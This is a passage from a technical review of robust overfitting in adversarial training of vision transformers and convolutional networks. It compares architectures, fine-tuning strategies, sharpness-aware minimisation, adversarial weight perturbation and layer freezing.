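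| ResNet | Convolutional | 54.18% | 17.52% | 15.90% | 14.32% |

ResNet was eight points better than ViT on the kind of attack used in training, but 15 points worse when it had to resist all the attacks. Not every transformer did better than every convolutional network, though. VGG, an old convolutional design, did as well as Swin, and CvT came last of the 20 networks. The gap between ViT and ResNet also shrank with more data. On ImageNet, ViT resisted all attacks on 24.77% of images and ResNet on 20.08%.

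Architectural details can matter as much as the kind of network. When Liu and colleagues reduced PVTv2's patches from four pixels to one, its accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks rose from 46.48% to 54.59%, but its accuracy under all attacks fell from 33.54% to 21.10%. Smaller patches seem to make a transformer rely more on local patterns, as a convolutional network does.

Liu and colleagues checked training and test robustness every ten epochs and report that none of their models suffered from robust overfitting. They also plotted how the loss changes around the trained weights of two networks. Adversarial training had made the loss surface sharper for ResNet but flatter for PVTv2. This is some evidence against SAFER's premise that sharpness is a sign of overfitting, although it is only a visual comparison of two models.

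*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a larger and more recent comparison, favours convolutional networks. It adversarially fine-tuned 40 pre-trained models on six small datasets with different losses and fine-tuning methods, 1,440 combinations in all. It tested them on clean images, three types of attack and common corruptions such as blur. The best model on every dataset was convolutional, and the best overall was ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design. Liu and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, whereas this benchmark used pre-trained models, which may partly explain the different results.

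Larger models did consistently better in this benchmark, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a high parameter count causes harmful overfitting. But the largest had only about 90 million parameters. The benchmark also compares test accuracies, not how robustness changes during training, so a transformer's lower score may not be due to overfitting.

### Does size make it worse?

The best evidence that model size matters comes from Wu, Gu and colleagues (*Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers*, 2022). They trained nineteen transformers from five families on ImageNet, using a one-step attack with a random starting point and a limit of 2/255, and tested them with 100-step PGD. In three of the families, the larger models were less robust. One large model, CaiT-S36, began to get worse partway through training and ended less robust than the much smaller CaiT-XXS24,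 which kept improving.

This is catastrophic overfitting, or something close to it. When Wu and colleagues repeated one training run three times, robust accuracy was very unstable and occasionally fell to zero. Randomly removing patches during training and using dropout (randomly setting some values to zero) in the attention layers each made it steadier, but both could lower the final accuracy.

The large Swin-Base model trained steadily, so size alone was not enough to cause the problem. Wu and colleagues suggest that Swin's windowed attention may help. The transformers were consistently more robust than the two ResNets in the comparison. CaiT-S36 is much larger than commonly used convolutional networks, so we can't tell whether a convolutional network of the same size would have overfitted too. This kind of collapse matters less for SAFER, which trains on PGD.

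### Why transformers need pre-training

Without pre-training, transformers can underfit during adversarial training. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained a ViT-B on CIFAR-10 from random weights, and it reached only about 30% robust accuracy on the training images. Starting from a model pre-trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs improved robustness by about 20 points. Pre-training on the much larger ImageNet-21k gave slightly lower robustness than pre-training on ImageNet.

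Pre-training on clean images doesn't by itself make a model robust. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) compared networks trained without adversarial examples. Under a very weak PGD attack (perturbation limit 0.001), a ResNet-50 pre-trained on a huge image collection had 24.7% robust accuracy, and a smaller ResNet-18 without this pre-training had 24.9%. So pre-training probably helps by giving adversarial training a better starting point, not because pre-trained features already resist attacks.

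Transformers also need more careful optimisation. Mo and colleagues found that ViT-B and DeiT-S stayed at 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing, without gradient clipping, which limits the size of the gradient at each update. With clipping, AutoAttack accuracy was 48.33% for ViT-B and 47.26% for DeiT-S. Clipping made almost no difference to convolutional networks.

The choice of data augmentation matters too. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), the strong augmentation normally used to train transformers worked well for adversarial training of a ResNet-50 but poorly for a transformer, XCiT-S. This could wrongly suggest that transformers are unsuited to adversarial training. The experiment is weak evidence about robust overfitting, because it used the checkpoint with the highest FGSM accuracy specifically to avoid it.

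Mo and colleagues saw a possible sign of overfitting when doubling training from 40 epochs to 80 helped neither ViT-B nor Swin-B and may have reduced their final robustness. But they kept the learning rate high until the last few epochs, so the models spent little time at the low learning rates at which Rice and colleagues saw robust accuracy decline. With longer training at those rates, the models might have overfit much more.

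### ARD and PRM

Mo and colleagues also proposed two remedies designed for transformers. Both weaken the attack at the start of training and then gradually restore it.

Attention random dropping, or ARD, changes the gradient that the attack uses. An attention layer adds its output to its input, so the gradient can travel back to the pixels either through the attention calculation or around it. ARD blocks the route through attention at random:

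$$\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = u \cdot \frac{\partial\, \text{Attention}(z)}{\partial z} + 1$$

Here $z$ is the input to the attention layer, $z'$ is the sum of its input and output, and $u$ is 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. The model's predictions don't change, but the attack follows a less accurate gradient. Perturbation random masking (PRM) instead removes the perturbation from a share of the patches, chosen at random, before each PGD step. If the share is 1, every step starts again from the clean image, so the attack never gets more than one small step away from it.

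Both $p$ and the share of masked patches start at 1 and fall steadily to 0 over the first 5 to 20 epochs. After that, training continues as ordinary PGD-AT.

On CIFAR-10, using both methods raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.6 to 2.4 points for the ViT, DeiT and Swin models. For ViT-B, it rose from 49.06% to 50.03%. The three ConViT models gained 15 to 18 points, but ordinary adversarial training had largely failed on them. ConViT-B's clean accuracy, for example, was 61.54% without the two methods and 85.80% with them.

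The small gains are less certain, because Mo and colleagues tried four warm-up lengths for each combination of model and method and kept the best. ARD alone reduced Swin-B's accuracy from 46.89% to 44.38%. Gopal and colleagues are therefore right that the methods give inconsistent results. They seem most useful for models that have trouble starting to learn, which is a different problem from overfitting late in training.

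### Fine-tuning with a one-step attack

A robust pre-trained model can make adversarial fine-tuning surprisingly stable. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) fine-tuned an adversarially pre-trained Swin-B with FGSM and with seven-step PGD. Averaged over several datasets, robust accuracy was only 0.39 points lower with FGSM than with PGD at a limit of 4/255, and 1.39 points lower at 8/255. FGSM took about a quarter of the time PGD did and gave slightly higher clean accuracy.

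Catastrophic overfitting did not occur at either limit. By contrast, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch in the same study with FGSM at 8/255 ended with almost no robustness to PGD. The two runs differ in both architecture and starting point, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training. In other research cited by the study, transformers trained from scratch also collapsed.

Training fewer weights made FGSM even more stable. Full fine-tuning collapsed between 12/255 and 16/255. Training only the bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its output) was stable up to 16/255, and training only the final classification layer did not collapse even at 32/255. Zhao and Bagchi suggest that freezing most of the model prevents its features from changing enough to cause the collapse.

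It also gave better results at an ordinary limit. These are the figures for FGSM on Caltech-256 at 8/255:

| What they trained | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 77.87% | 50.13% |
| Final layer only | 86.74% | 52.21% |
| Biases and final layer | 84.81% | 55.50% |
| Small added layers (adapters) and final layer | 86.92% | 56.86% |

This is encouraging for SAFER, which also freezes most of the model, although none of these methods chooses layers by their sharpness. Zhao and Bagchi's main comparisons on Caltech-256 use the highest robust accuracy reached during training, so they would not show a gradual decline afterwards. With PGD, full fine-tuning took 13.50 hours and training only the final layer took 11.98 hours, so freezing saved little time.

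### Starting from a model that isn't robust

Most public pre-trained models have had no adversarial training, and fine-tuning them can go much worse. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) tested six such models on five datasets and found that a strong attack at the start of fine-tuning can stop a model from learning the new task. With perturbations limited to 4/255, clean accuracy began to rise after about 10 epochs on Caltech-256, 25 on a car dataset, and more than 30 on an aircraft dataset. Longer delays were associated with lower final accuracy.

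The proposed remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, starts with clean images and then steadily raises the perturbation limit to its target. The results on the aircraft dataset, with a limit of 4/255 for both training and testing, show how much difference this can make.

| Model | Clean, fixed limit | Clean, rising limit | Robust, fixed limit | Robust, rising limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 6.4% | 58.6% | 2.8% | 13.2% |
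| Swin | 7.7% | 73.8% | 4.8% | 32.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 7.6% | 78.4% | 4.5% | 38.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 8.4% | 53.1% | 2.9% | 11.1% |

The two convolutional networks failed as badly as the transformers, so the problem isn't specific to transformers. It isn't overfitting either, because the models hardly learned the task. Epsilon-Scheduling doesn't always improve robustness at the largest perturbation size allowed. On a dataset of dog breeds, it raised ViT's clean accuracy from 56.40% to 70.69%, but robust accuracy at that size fell from 19.97% to 15.69%. Ngnawé and colleagues prefer to average accuracy over all perturbation sizes up to the limit, and by that measure the schedule still helped.

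These failures are consistent with Zhao and Bagchi's results, because their Swin-B was already robust when fine-tuning began. Mo and colleagues did succeed with non-robust models, but on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, which each have only ten broad classes. Those classes are much easier to tell apart than similar types of aircraft. ARD and PRM also resemble Epsilon-Scheduling, since all three begin with weaker attacks.

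Robust pre-training may matter less when fine-tuning is long and can change every weight. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, robustly pre-trained models took the top three places after five epochs of full fine-tuning and when only the final layer was trainable. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best robustly pre-trained model ranked ninth, behind models with ordinary pre-training.

### Drift from the original weights

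Adversarial fine-tuning can also damage what a model learned in pre-training. The model CLIP matches images with text descriptions, so it can classify images from datasets it has never trained on. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, fine-tuned CLIP on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. During training, adversarial fine-tuning moved the model's weights further from their original values than ordinary fine-tuning did.

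The adversarially tuned model became more robust on many other datasets, but its clean accuracy on them fell considerably. Wang, Zhang and colleagues call this overfitting to the fine-tuning dataset. It differs from robust overfitting, which shows up on new images from the same dataset. How far the model drifted doesn't by itself show that drift caused the drop in accuracy, because a model may need to change a lot to become robust.

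However, their remedy suggests that staying close to the original model's behaviour helps. They added one penalty when the new model's predictions on adversarial images differed from the original CLIP's, and another when predictions differed between clean and adversarial images. Average robust accuracy was 4.99 points higher than with the best earlier method, and average clean accuracy was 8.72 points higher. Freezing layers also limits how far a model can drift, but it restricts the weights instead of the predictions.

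### A theorem about harmless overfitting

In benign overfitting, a model fits its training examples almost perfectly and still does well on new ones. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proved that this can happen in adversarial training of a very simple transformer.

In their setup, each image has $M$ patches, and each patch is a vector of $d$ numbers. One patch contains a signal that reveals the class. It is the same for every image in a class, and the signals for the two classes are at right angles and have the same length, $\|\mu\|$. All the other patches are random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The signal-to-noise ratio is

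$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\sigma\sqrt{d}}$$

The model has one attention layer, followed by a fixed output layer. It starts from small random weights and trains on $N$ images. The attacker can move each patch by an ℓ2 distance of up to $\tau$. The outcome depends on the size of $\tau$ relative to the length of the signal. In the table, $d_h$ is the number of entries in the query and key vectors, and the boundaries omit constants.

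| Attack strength | What happens in training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $\tau$ up to $\|\mu\| / \log d_h$ | Attention learns to focus on the signal, much as in ordinary training | Benign overfitting if $N \cdot \text{SNR}^2$ is large enough |
| $\tau$ above that, but still within a constant multiple of $\|\mu\|$ | Attention stays nearly equal across patches, so the model is effectively linear | Benign overfitting is still possible, but it needs a higher $N \cdot \text{SNR}^2$ and about $M$ times as many training steps |
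| $\tau \ge \|\mu\|$ | The attack can overwhelm the signal | Every classifier has a robust error of at least 25% |

Under the conditions in the first two rows, the robust test error is very likely to be at most

$$\exp\left(-C \cdot d \cdot \text{SNR}^2 \left(1 - \frac{\tau}{\|\mu\|}\right)^2\right)$$

where $C$ is a positive constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Suppose that $C \cdot d \cdot \text{SNR}^2 = 10$. Without an attack, $\tau/\|\mu\| = 0$ and the bound is $e^{-10}$, or about 0.0045%. If the attacker can move each patch by half the length of the signal, the last factor is $0.5^2 = 0.25$. The bound is then $e^{-2.5}$, or about 8.2%, which is roughly 1,800 times as high. Halving the noise would double the SNR and bring the bound back to 0.0045%.

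The bound can't hold all the way up to $\tau = \|\mu\|$. Because the two signals are at right angles, an attacker who can move a patch by about $0.71\|\mu\|$ can move either signal to the point halfway between them. The two classes then look identical, so no classifier can get below 50% error.

The theorem shows that a transformer's attention layer doesn't make harmful overfitting inevitable. We can't infer from it how often real transformers overfit, or whether they overfit more than convolutional networks. Its model has no pre-training and none of the MLP layers that hold most of a real transformer's weights. Every training image contains a clear signal that the network can learn, which excludes the unlearnable images that cause overfitting in Lee and Chung's theory.

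Zhang and colleagues saw similar patterns in experiments on real images, including some with a full-sized ViT, but they rescaled the images and added noise to control the SNR. Their experiments on artificial data used at most 22 training images. The proof requires $d$ to be much larger than $N^2$. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so $N^2$ is 2.5 billion, while the patch vectors in a ViT-B have 768 entries.

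## How does sharpness-aware minimisation work, and why might it reduce overfitting?

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network to find weights whose loss stays low even when they change slightly. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* to help ordinary image classifiers do better on new images. The usual explanation is that the same weights give slightly different losses on training images and new images. If training ends in a narrow valley of the training loss, this small mismatch can put the weights partway up the valley's side on new images, whereas in a wide valley it raises the loss only slightly.

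A method closely related to SAM has almost eliminated robust overfitting in several experiments with convolutional networks, but it is less clear that flatter minima are the reason.

### Sharpness and the bound behind SAM

Let $w$ be all the weights of a network in one long vector, and let $L(w)$ be the training loss. Sharpness is the largest rise in loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

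$$\max_{\|v\|_2 \le \rho} L(w + v) - L(w)$$

This is like an adversarial attack on the weights instead of the pixels. Foret and colleagues recommend $\rho = 0.05$ as a default. That would change each weight by about 0.000005 if it were spread evenly over the 86 million weights of a ViT-B.

They justified SAM with a bound on the loss for new data. For a network with $k$ weights and $n$ training examples, the following holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

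$$L_{\text{new}}(w) \le \max_{\|v\|_2 \le \rho} L(w + v) + \sqrt{\frac{C}{n - 1}}, \qquad C = k \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{a\|w\|_2}{\rho}\right)^2\right) + 4\log(n/\delta) + c$$

Here $a = 1 + \sqrt{(\log n)/k}$, which is very close to 1 for a large network, and $c$ stands for further terms that grow only logarithmically.

The first term on the right is the training loss plus the sharpness. The square-root term grows with the number of weights and with their size relative to $\rho$. The theorem assumes that adding random noise to the weights would not, on average, lower the loss on new data.

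For large networks, the extra term makes the bound useless as a guarantee. The proof treats the loss as a number between 0 and 1, and the extra term alone exceeds 1 whenever

$$\|w\|_2^2 > \rho^2\left(e^{4n/k} - 1\right).$$

For a ViT-B trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images with $\rho = 0.05$, this happens once the weight vector is longer than about 0.0024. A typical weight would then be about 0.0000003, far smaller than in any useful network. Foret and colleagues replaced the extra term with an ordinary penalty on large weights, so the bound is better understood as the inspiration for SAM than as proof that it works.

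The proof also begins with random changes to the weights and only later substitutes the worst change, so in theory a low average rise in loss would do just as well as a low maximum. But Foret and colleagues got better test accuracy by moving the weights in the worst direction than by moving them the same distance in a random one.

### The two steps of SAM

SAM uses the gradient of the loss to estimate the worst nearby weights, because finding them exactly is impractical. If $g$ is the gradient at weights $w$, then for a small change $v$, $L(w + v)$ is roughly $L(w) + v \cdot g$. For a fixed length of $v$, this is largest when $v$ points along $g$. Each update has two steps.

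1. Compute the gradient $g = \nabla L(w)$ on a batch of images, and climb to $\hat{w} = w + \rho\, g / \|g\|_2$.
2. Compute the gradient $\nabla L(\hat{w})$ at this higher point, go back to $w$, and apply it there: $w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \nabla L(\hat{w})$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

For example, suppose a network has only two weights and the loss is $L = \frac{1}{2}(10w_1^2 + w_2^2)$, which curves ten times as strongly in the first direction as in the second. At (0.1, 0.1), the gradient is (1, 0.1). With $\rho = 0.05$, SAM first moves the weights uphill to about (0.150, 0.105), where the gradient is about (1.50, 0.105), roughly 50% larger in the steep direction and 5% larger in the flatter one. With a learning rate of 0.05, an ordinary update would move the weights from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.050, 0.095), whereas SAM moves them to about (0.025, 0.095).

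For a loss of this shape, SAM multiplies the gradient in a direction with curvature $h$ by $1 + \rho h / \|g\|_2$. The climb always has length $\rho$, so its effect grows as the gradient shrinks. At (0.001, 0.001), close to the minimum, an ordinary update would halve the first weight to 0.0005. A SAM update would move it to about −0.024, on the opposite side of the valley, and the second weight only to 0.0007. SAM therefore has trouble settling in a narrow valley, which could push the weights towards wider valleys in a real network that has many of them.

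Finding the worst point more accurately doesn't seem to matter much. When Foret and colleagues took five climbing steps instead of one, they found nearby weights with considerably higher loss, but test error on CIFAR-10 stayed at 2.77%. SAM also worked better when they computed a separate climb for each small group of images, although the theorem concerns a single climb for the whole training set.

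SAM's second gradient doubles the computation in ordinary training, but in adversarial training with 20-step PGD it adds only one backward pass to the usual 21.

### Evidence from ordinary training

SAM reduced overfitting in ordinary training. Without it, a ResNet-101 on ImageNet had 20.9% test error after 200 epochs and 22.3% after 400. With SAM, the error was 19.4% after 200 epochs and 19.0% after 400. SAM also reached flatter regions of the loss. In another network, the largest curvature in any direction was about 24 without SAM and 1 with it.

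The experiments on wrong labels are more relevant to robust overfitting. Foret and colleagues randomly changed some of the CIFAR-10 training labels and tested on correctly labelled images. With 40% of the labels changed, test accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 93.4% with SAM. With 80% changed, accuracy was 26.2% with ordinary training and 77.9% with SAM.

A network can only fit a wrong label by memorising the image, so SAM appears to discourage memorisation. Dong, Xu and colleagues and Lee and Chung attribute robust overfitting to memorisation, which is a good reason to expect SAM to help there too. But these networks trained on clean images, and an image that is hard to classify under attack differs from a mislabelled one.

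### Changing images and weights together

Combining SAM with adversarial training means minimising the loss under two attacks at once:

$$\min_w \max_{\|v\| \le \rho} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(w + v,\; x_i + \delta_i,\; y_i)$$

PGD computes a separate change $\delta_i$ for each image, but all the images in a batch share the same weight change $v$. The weight change therefore has to raise the loss across many images, whereas PGD can fit each $\delta_i$ to the peculiarities of a single image.

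Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) proposed a similar method, AWP, in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, a few months before SAM. AWP first runs PGD on the images. It then holds the adversarial images fixed, moves the weights to raise the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it at the original weights. With the default settings, these are SAM's two steps on adversarial images. AWP can also repeat the weight step or alternate between attacking the images and attacking the weights, but Wu, Xia and Wang found little or no benefit from either. The default version takes about 8% longer than PGD-AT with a ten-step attack.

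The main difference is in how far each layer moves. SAM has one distance for all the weights, and the layers with the largest gradients use up most of it. AWP limits the change in each layer $l$ to a fixed fraction of that layer's size:

$$\|v_l\| \le \gamma \|w_l\|$$

Suppose one layer has weights of length 10 and a gradient of length 0.1, while another has weights of length 1 and a gradient of length 1. With $\rho = 0.05$, SAM changes the first layer's weights by about 0.05% of their length and the second's by about 5%. With $\gamma = 0.005$, AWP changes both by 0.5%. Neither method accounts for curvature, which differs more than tenfold between layers in CLIP, according to *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026).

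Wu, Xia and Wang found that adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) greatly reduced robust overfitting in most of their experiments. They trained a ResNet-18 variant for 200 epochs and measured its robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack (PGD-20).

| Dataset and limit | PGD-AT, best | PGD-AT, last | AWP, best | AWP, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 53.36% | 44.49% | 59.12% | 55.87% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 52.79% | 44.44% | 55.39% | 54.73% |
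| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 27.22% | 20.82% | 30.71% | 30.28% |
| SVHN, ℓ2 | 66.87% | 65.03% | 72.57% | 67.73% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 69.15% | 65.93% | 72.69% | 72.08% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 41.33% | 35.27% | 45.60% | 44.66% |

On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ limit, AWP reduced the drop in robust accuracy from the best checkpoint to the last from 8.35 points to 0.66. The exception was SVHN under the ℓ2 limit, where AWP increased the drop from 1.84 points to 4.84, though the model trained with AWP was still more robust at the last checkpoint.

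AWP also improved the best checkpoint in every row, so it did better than early stopping alone. The improvement was smaller under AutoAttack. With larger networks on CIFAR-10, AWP raised the best AutoAttack accuracy of five training methods by 0.5 to 3.1 points. PGD-AT's accuracy rose from 52.60% to 54.04%. A method that already used extra unlabelled images gained the least.

*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes AWP's gain mainly to the suppression of robust overfitting. It found that small weight changes improved the best robust accuracy somewhat, but large ones reduced it considerably. Wu, Xia and Wang also found that a large $\gamma$ lowered robust accuracy on both training and test images, even though it gave their flattest loss surface.

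### Does a flatter loss go with better robustness?

Wu, Xia and Wang judged flatness by plotting the loss around the trained weights. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured it by changing the weights, running PGD again and recording how much the loss under attack rose. They did this for ResNet-18 networks they had trained on CIFAR-10 with many versions of adversarial training.

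One kind of weight change was random, by up to half the length of each layer's weights. The other was the most damaging one found, limited to 0.075% of that length. In the table, lower numbers are better throughout, and errors are measured under AutoAttack. Entropy-SGD is another optimiser that favours flat regions, and AutoAugment is a strong set of image augmentations.

| Method | Test error, last | Test error, early-stopped | Training error, last | Loss rise, random | Loss rise, worst |
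|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled images | 48.9% | 48.9% | 43.2% | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| AutoAugment | 54.0% | 53.5% | 47.9% | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| AWP | 54.3% | 53.6% | 43.1% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| TRADES | 56.7% | 53.4% | 15.8% | 0.57 | 2.25 |
| Entropy-SGD | 58.6% | 56.9% | 46.1% | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| PGD-AT | 62.8% | 54.6% | 10.7% | 1.21 | 6.48 |

Across all of Stutz and colleagues' models, flatness under random weight changes had a correlation of 0.85 with the loss on attacked test images. The correlation was only 0.54 for flatness under the worst-case changes that AWP targets, although they warn that this measure depends heavily on the size of the change. During PGD-AT, the loss surface became sharper just as robust overfitting began.

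Flatness seems to be better at limiting the rise in error late in training than at lowering the best error reached. Entropy-SGD produced the flattest network in the table under random changes, and its error rose by only 1.7 points after the best checkpoint, compared with 8.2 for PGD-AT. But with early stopping, its error was 2.3 points higher than PGD-AT's. AWP beat PGD-AT by 8.5 points at the end of training and by only one point with early stopping.

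AWP may also have succeeded because it largely stopped the network from fitting its training set. Its robust training error ended at 43.1%, compared with 10.7% for PGD-AT. This is consistent with Yu, Han and colleagues' finding that raising the loss on easy examples prevents robust overfitting. Flatness may partly be a side effect of fitting the training images less closely. Early stopping has the same side effect, since it picks a checkpoint from before the loss surface becomes sharp.

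### SAM without adversarial examples

SAM can make a network slightly more robust even if it trains only on clean images. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, explain this with a single layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$. Changing the input by $\delta$ or the matrix by $\Delta$ gives

$$W(x + \delta) = Wx + W\delta, \qquad (W + \Delta)x = Wx + \Delta x.$$

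Either way, the later layers receive $Wx$ plus a small disturbance, so a network trained to tolerate one kind might also tolerate the other. This is only an analogy, because an attacker can choose $\delta$ separately for each image, and the resulting disturbances may be quite different from those in SAM.

They also analysed a simple linear classifier. One input feature matches the label with probability $p$, and a small attack can't change its sign. Another $d$ features each have a small average $\mu$ in the direction of the label, plus random noise, so an attacker can easily reverse them. The more the classifier relies on the dependable feature, the more robust it is. In ordinary training, the ratio of that feature's weight to the total weight of the others is

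$$R = \frac{\ln p - \ln(1 - p)}{2 d \mu}.$$

Adversarial training with perturbation limit $\epsilon$ replaces $\mu$ with $\mu - \epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is half of $\mu$, the ratio $R$ doubles. SAM changes $R$ to about $R\left(1 + \frac{2}{3}\rho^2\right)$, an increase of less than 1% for $\rho = 0.1$. Both methods shift the classifier in the same direction, but SAM shifts it much less.

The experiments showed a larger effect, but SAM was still much less effective than adversarial training. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for a small convolutional network with an ℓ2 limit of 32/255, a quarter of the usual limit.

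| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (SGD) | 94.5% | 31.7% | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7% | 51.8% | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 limit 128/255 | 89.2% | 84.8% | 64.2% | 57.5% |

Zhang, He and colleagues lead with an increase from 3.4% to 25.4% on CIFAR-100, but this is measured against a weaker baseline trained with the Adam optimiser. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the baseline is 11.4%. Some of the CIFAR-10 figures are also uncertain, since the result for $\rho = 0.3$ is 47.8% in one table and 57.8% in another.

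They recommend SAM as a substitute for adversarial training when clean accuracy matters more. However, mild adversarial training may be a better compromise. On CIFAR-100, training with an ℓ2 limit of only 16/255 gave 74.3% clean and 57.9% robust accuracy, compared with 77.8% and 30.1% for SAM with $\rho = 0.5$. Adversarial training had 3.5 points lower clean accuracy but nearly twice the robust accuracy, though it took several times as much computation.

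The benefit was smaller still for a transformer. With DeiT on CIFAR-10, SAM raised AutoAttack accuracy from 21.3% to 24.2%, while adversarial training reached 51.9%. Any large gain in a transformer's robustness from SAM would probably have to come from reducing overfitting during adversarial training.

### The same network can be sharp or flat

The main theoretical objection to sharpness is that it depends on how a network's weights are scaled. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that multiplying the weights of one layer in a ReLU network by a positive number, and dividing those of the next layer by the same number, changes the sharpness but leaves every prediction the same. They proved that the weights at almost any minimum of a simple ReLU network can be rescaled in this way to make the largest curvature as high as one likes.

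Suppose a network with two weights outputs $w_2 \cdot \text{ReLU}(w_1 x)$ and is trained to output 1 when $x = 1$. For positive weights, the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2$. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give identical predictions and zero loss. But moving the weights by a distance of up to 0.05 can raise the loss to 0.0026 when starting from (1, 1) and to 0.125 when starting from (10, 0.1), about 48 times as much.

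Stutz and colleagues saw the same thing in a real network, where rescaling an adversarially trained ResNet-18 changed its largest curvature from 1990 to either 505 or 7936 without affecting its robustness. Transformers can be rescaled similarly, because multiplying an attention layer's query matrix by a number and dividing its key matrix by the same number doesn't change how well any query matches any key.

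The standard reply is to measure changes relative to the weights. Adaptive sharpness limits each weight's change in proportion to its size:

$$\max_{\|v / |w|\| \le \rho} L(w + v) - L(w)$$

The division here is done entry by entry. In the two-weight example, raising both weights by 5% increases the loss to 0.0053 from either starting point. AWP's layer-by-layer limit and Stutz and colleagues' measures also allow for rescaling, so the objection doesn't undermine their results, but it does apply to plain SAM, which can update two equivalent networks differently.

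The problem may be less serious when training also penalises large weights. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives guarantees for an idealised transformer that minimises its training loss, sharpness and weight size together. Simple rescalings that reduce sharpness often make the weights larger, which offsets some of the benefit under the combined measure. The guarantees still depend somewhat on scale, and they cover learning simple functions of binary strings, not resisting attacks on images.

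### Does sharpness predict anything in transformers?

Even a sharpness measure that allows for rescaling may be a poor predictor of how well a model will do on new data. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested adaptive sharpness, mostly on transformers, and found that it predicted generalisation poorly.

- Among 56 ViT-B models trained from scratch on ImageNet, the correlation between sharpness and test error was either close to zero or negative, which means that flatter models tended to do worse.
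- Among 72 CLIP models, all but one of them fine-tuned on ImageNet, sharpness did not identify the most accurate. On drawings, sketches and unusually difficult photographs, the sharper models consistently did better.
- For 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation never exceeded 0.04.

The learning rate probably explains the result for CLIP. A high learning rate tends to produce a flatter model, but it also makes larger changes to the pre-trained features, which help CLIP handle unfamiliar images. So in fine-tuning, a flatter model can simply be one that has moved further from a good starting point.

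To check whether large datasets or incomplete training were the cause, Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 ResNets and 200 ViTs on CIFAR-10 until training error was at most 1%. Among ResNets trained with the same augmentation, flatter models did better, but this pattern did not hold across different kinds of augmentation. The ViTs showed no strong positive correlation between flatness and performance, even among models trained with the same augmentation.

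This contradicts Stutz and colleagues less directly than it seems to. They studied networks that were trained on adversarial images and overfitted badly, whereas Andriushchenko and colleagues studied ordinary training and did not test adversarial attacks. Sharpness may indicate severe robust overfitting without reliably predicting smaller differences between models. Neither study covers adversarially fine-tuned transformers, the kind of model SAFER produces.

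Researchers are still looking for better measures of sharpness. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes one that depends on how curvature is distributed across directions, and reports that it correlates strongly with performance on new data. The paper also stresses that a measure must allow for rescaling, but that this is not enough, because measures that allow for it can still differ greatly in how well they predict performance.

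SAM may also work for reasons other than flatness. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied simple two-layer ReLU networks in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*. In some cases, flatness guaranteed good performance on new data. In others, some of the flattest possible networks did badly on new data, and methods that minimise sharpness failed to find good ones. In a third group, some of the flattest networks also did badly, but the methods still found good ones. A drop in sharpness is therefore weak evidence that SAM has reduced overfitting, and the gap between the best and last checkpoints is a more direct test.

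## Why train only some layers, and how are they chosen?

SAFER trains only a few selected layers and uses SAM to update their weights. This is meant to let the model become more robust while limiting its capacity to memorise its training images. The choice of layers seems to matter a lot. In one experiment on a convolutional network, training a few selected layers beat ordinary adversarial training by about two points, while training random layers fell almost eight points short of it.

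### The case for freezing

Freezing can't help a model fit its training data. Let $\theta_S$ be the trainable weights and $\theta_F$ the rest, which stay at their current values $\theta_F^0$. If $R$ is the average loss on attacked training images, then

$$\min_{\theta_S} R(\theta_S, \theta_F^0) \;\ge\; \min_{\theta_S,\, \theta_F} R(\theta_S, \theta_F),$$

because the search on the right includes every option on the left. Any benefit has to come from a smaller gap between training and test robustness, or from an easier search.

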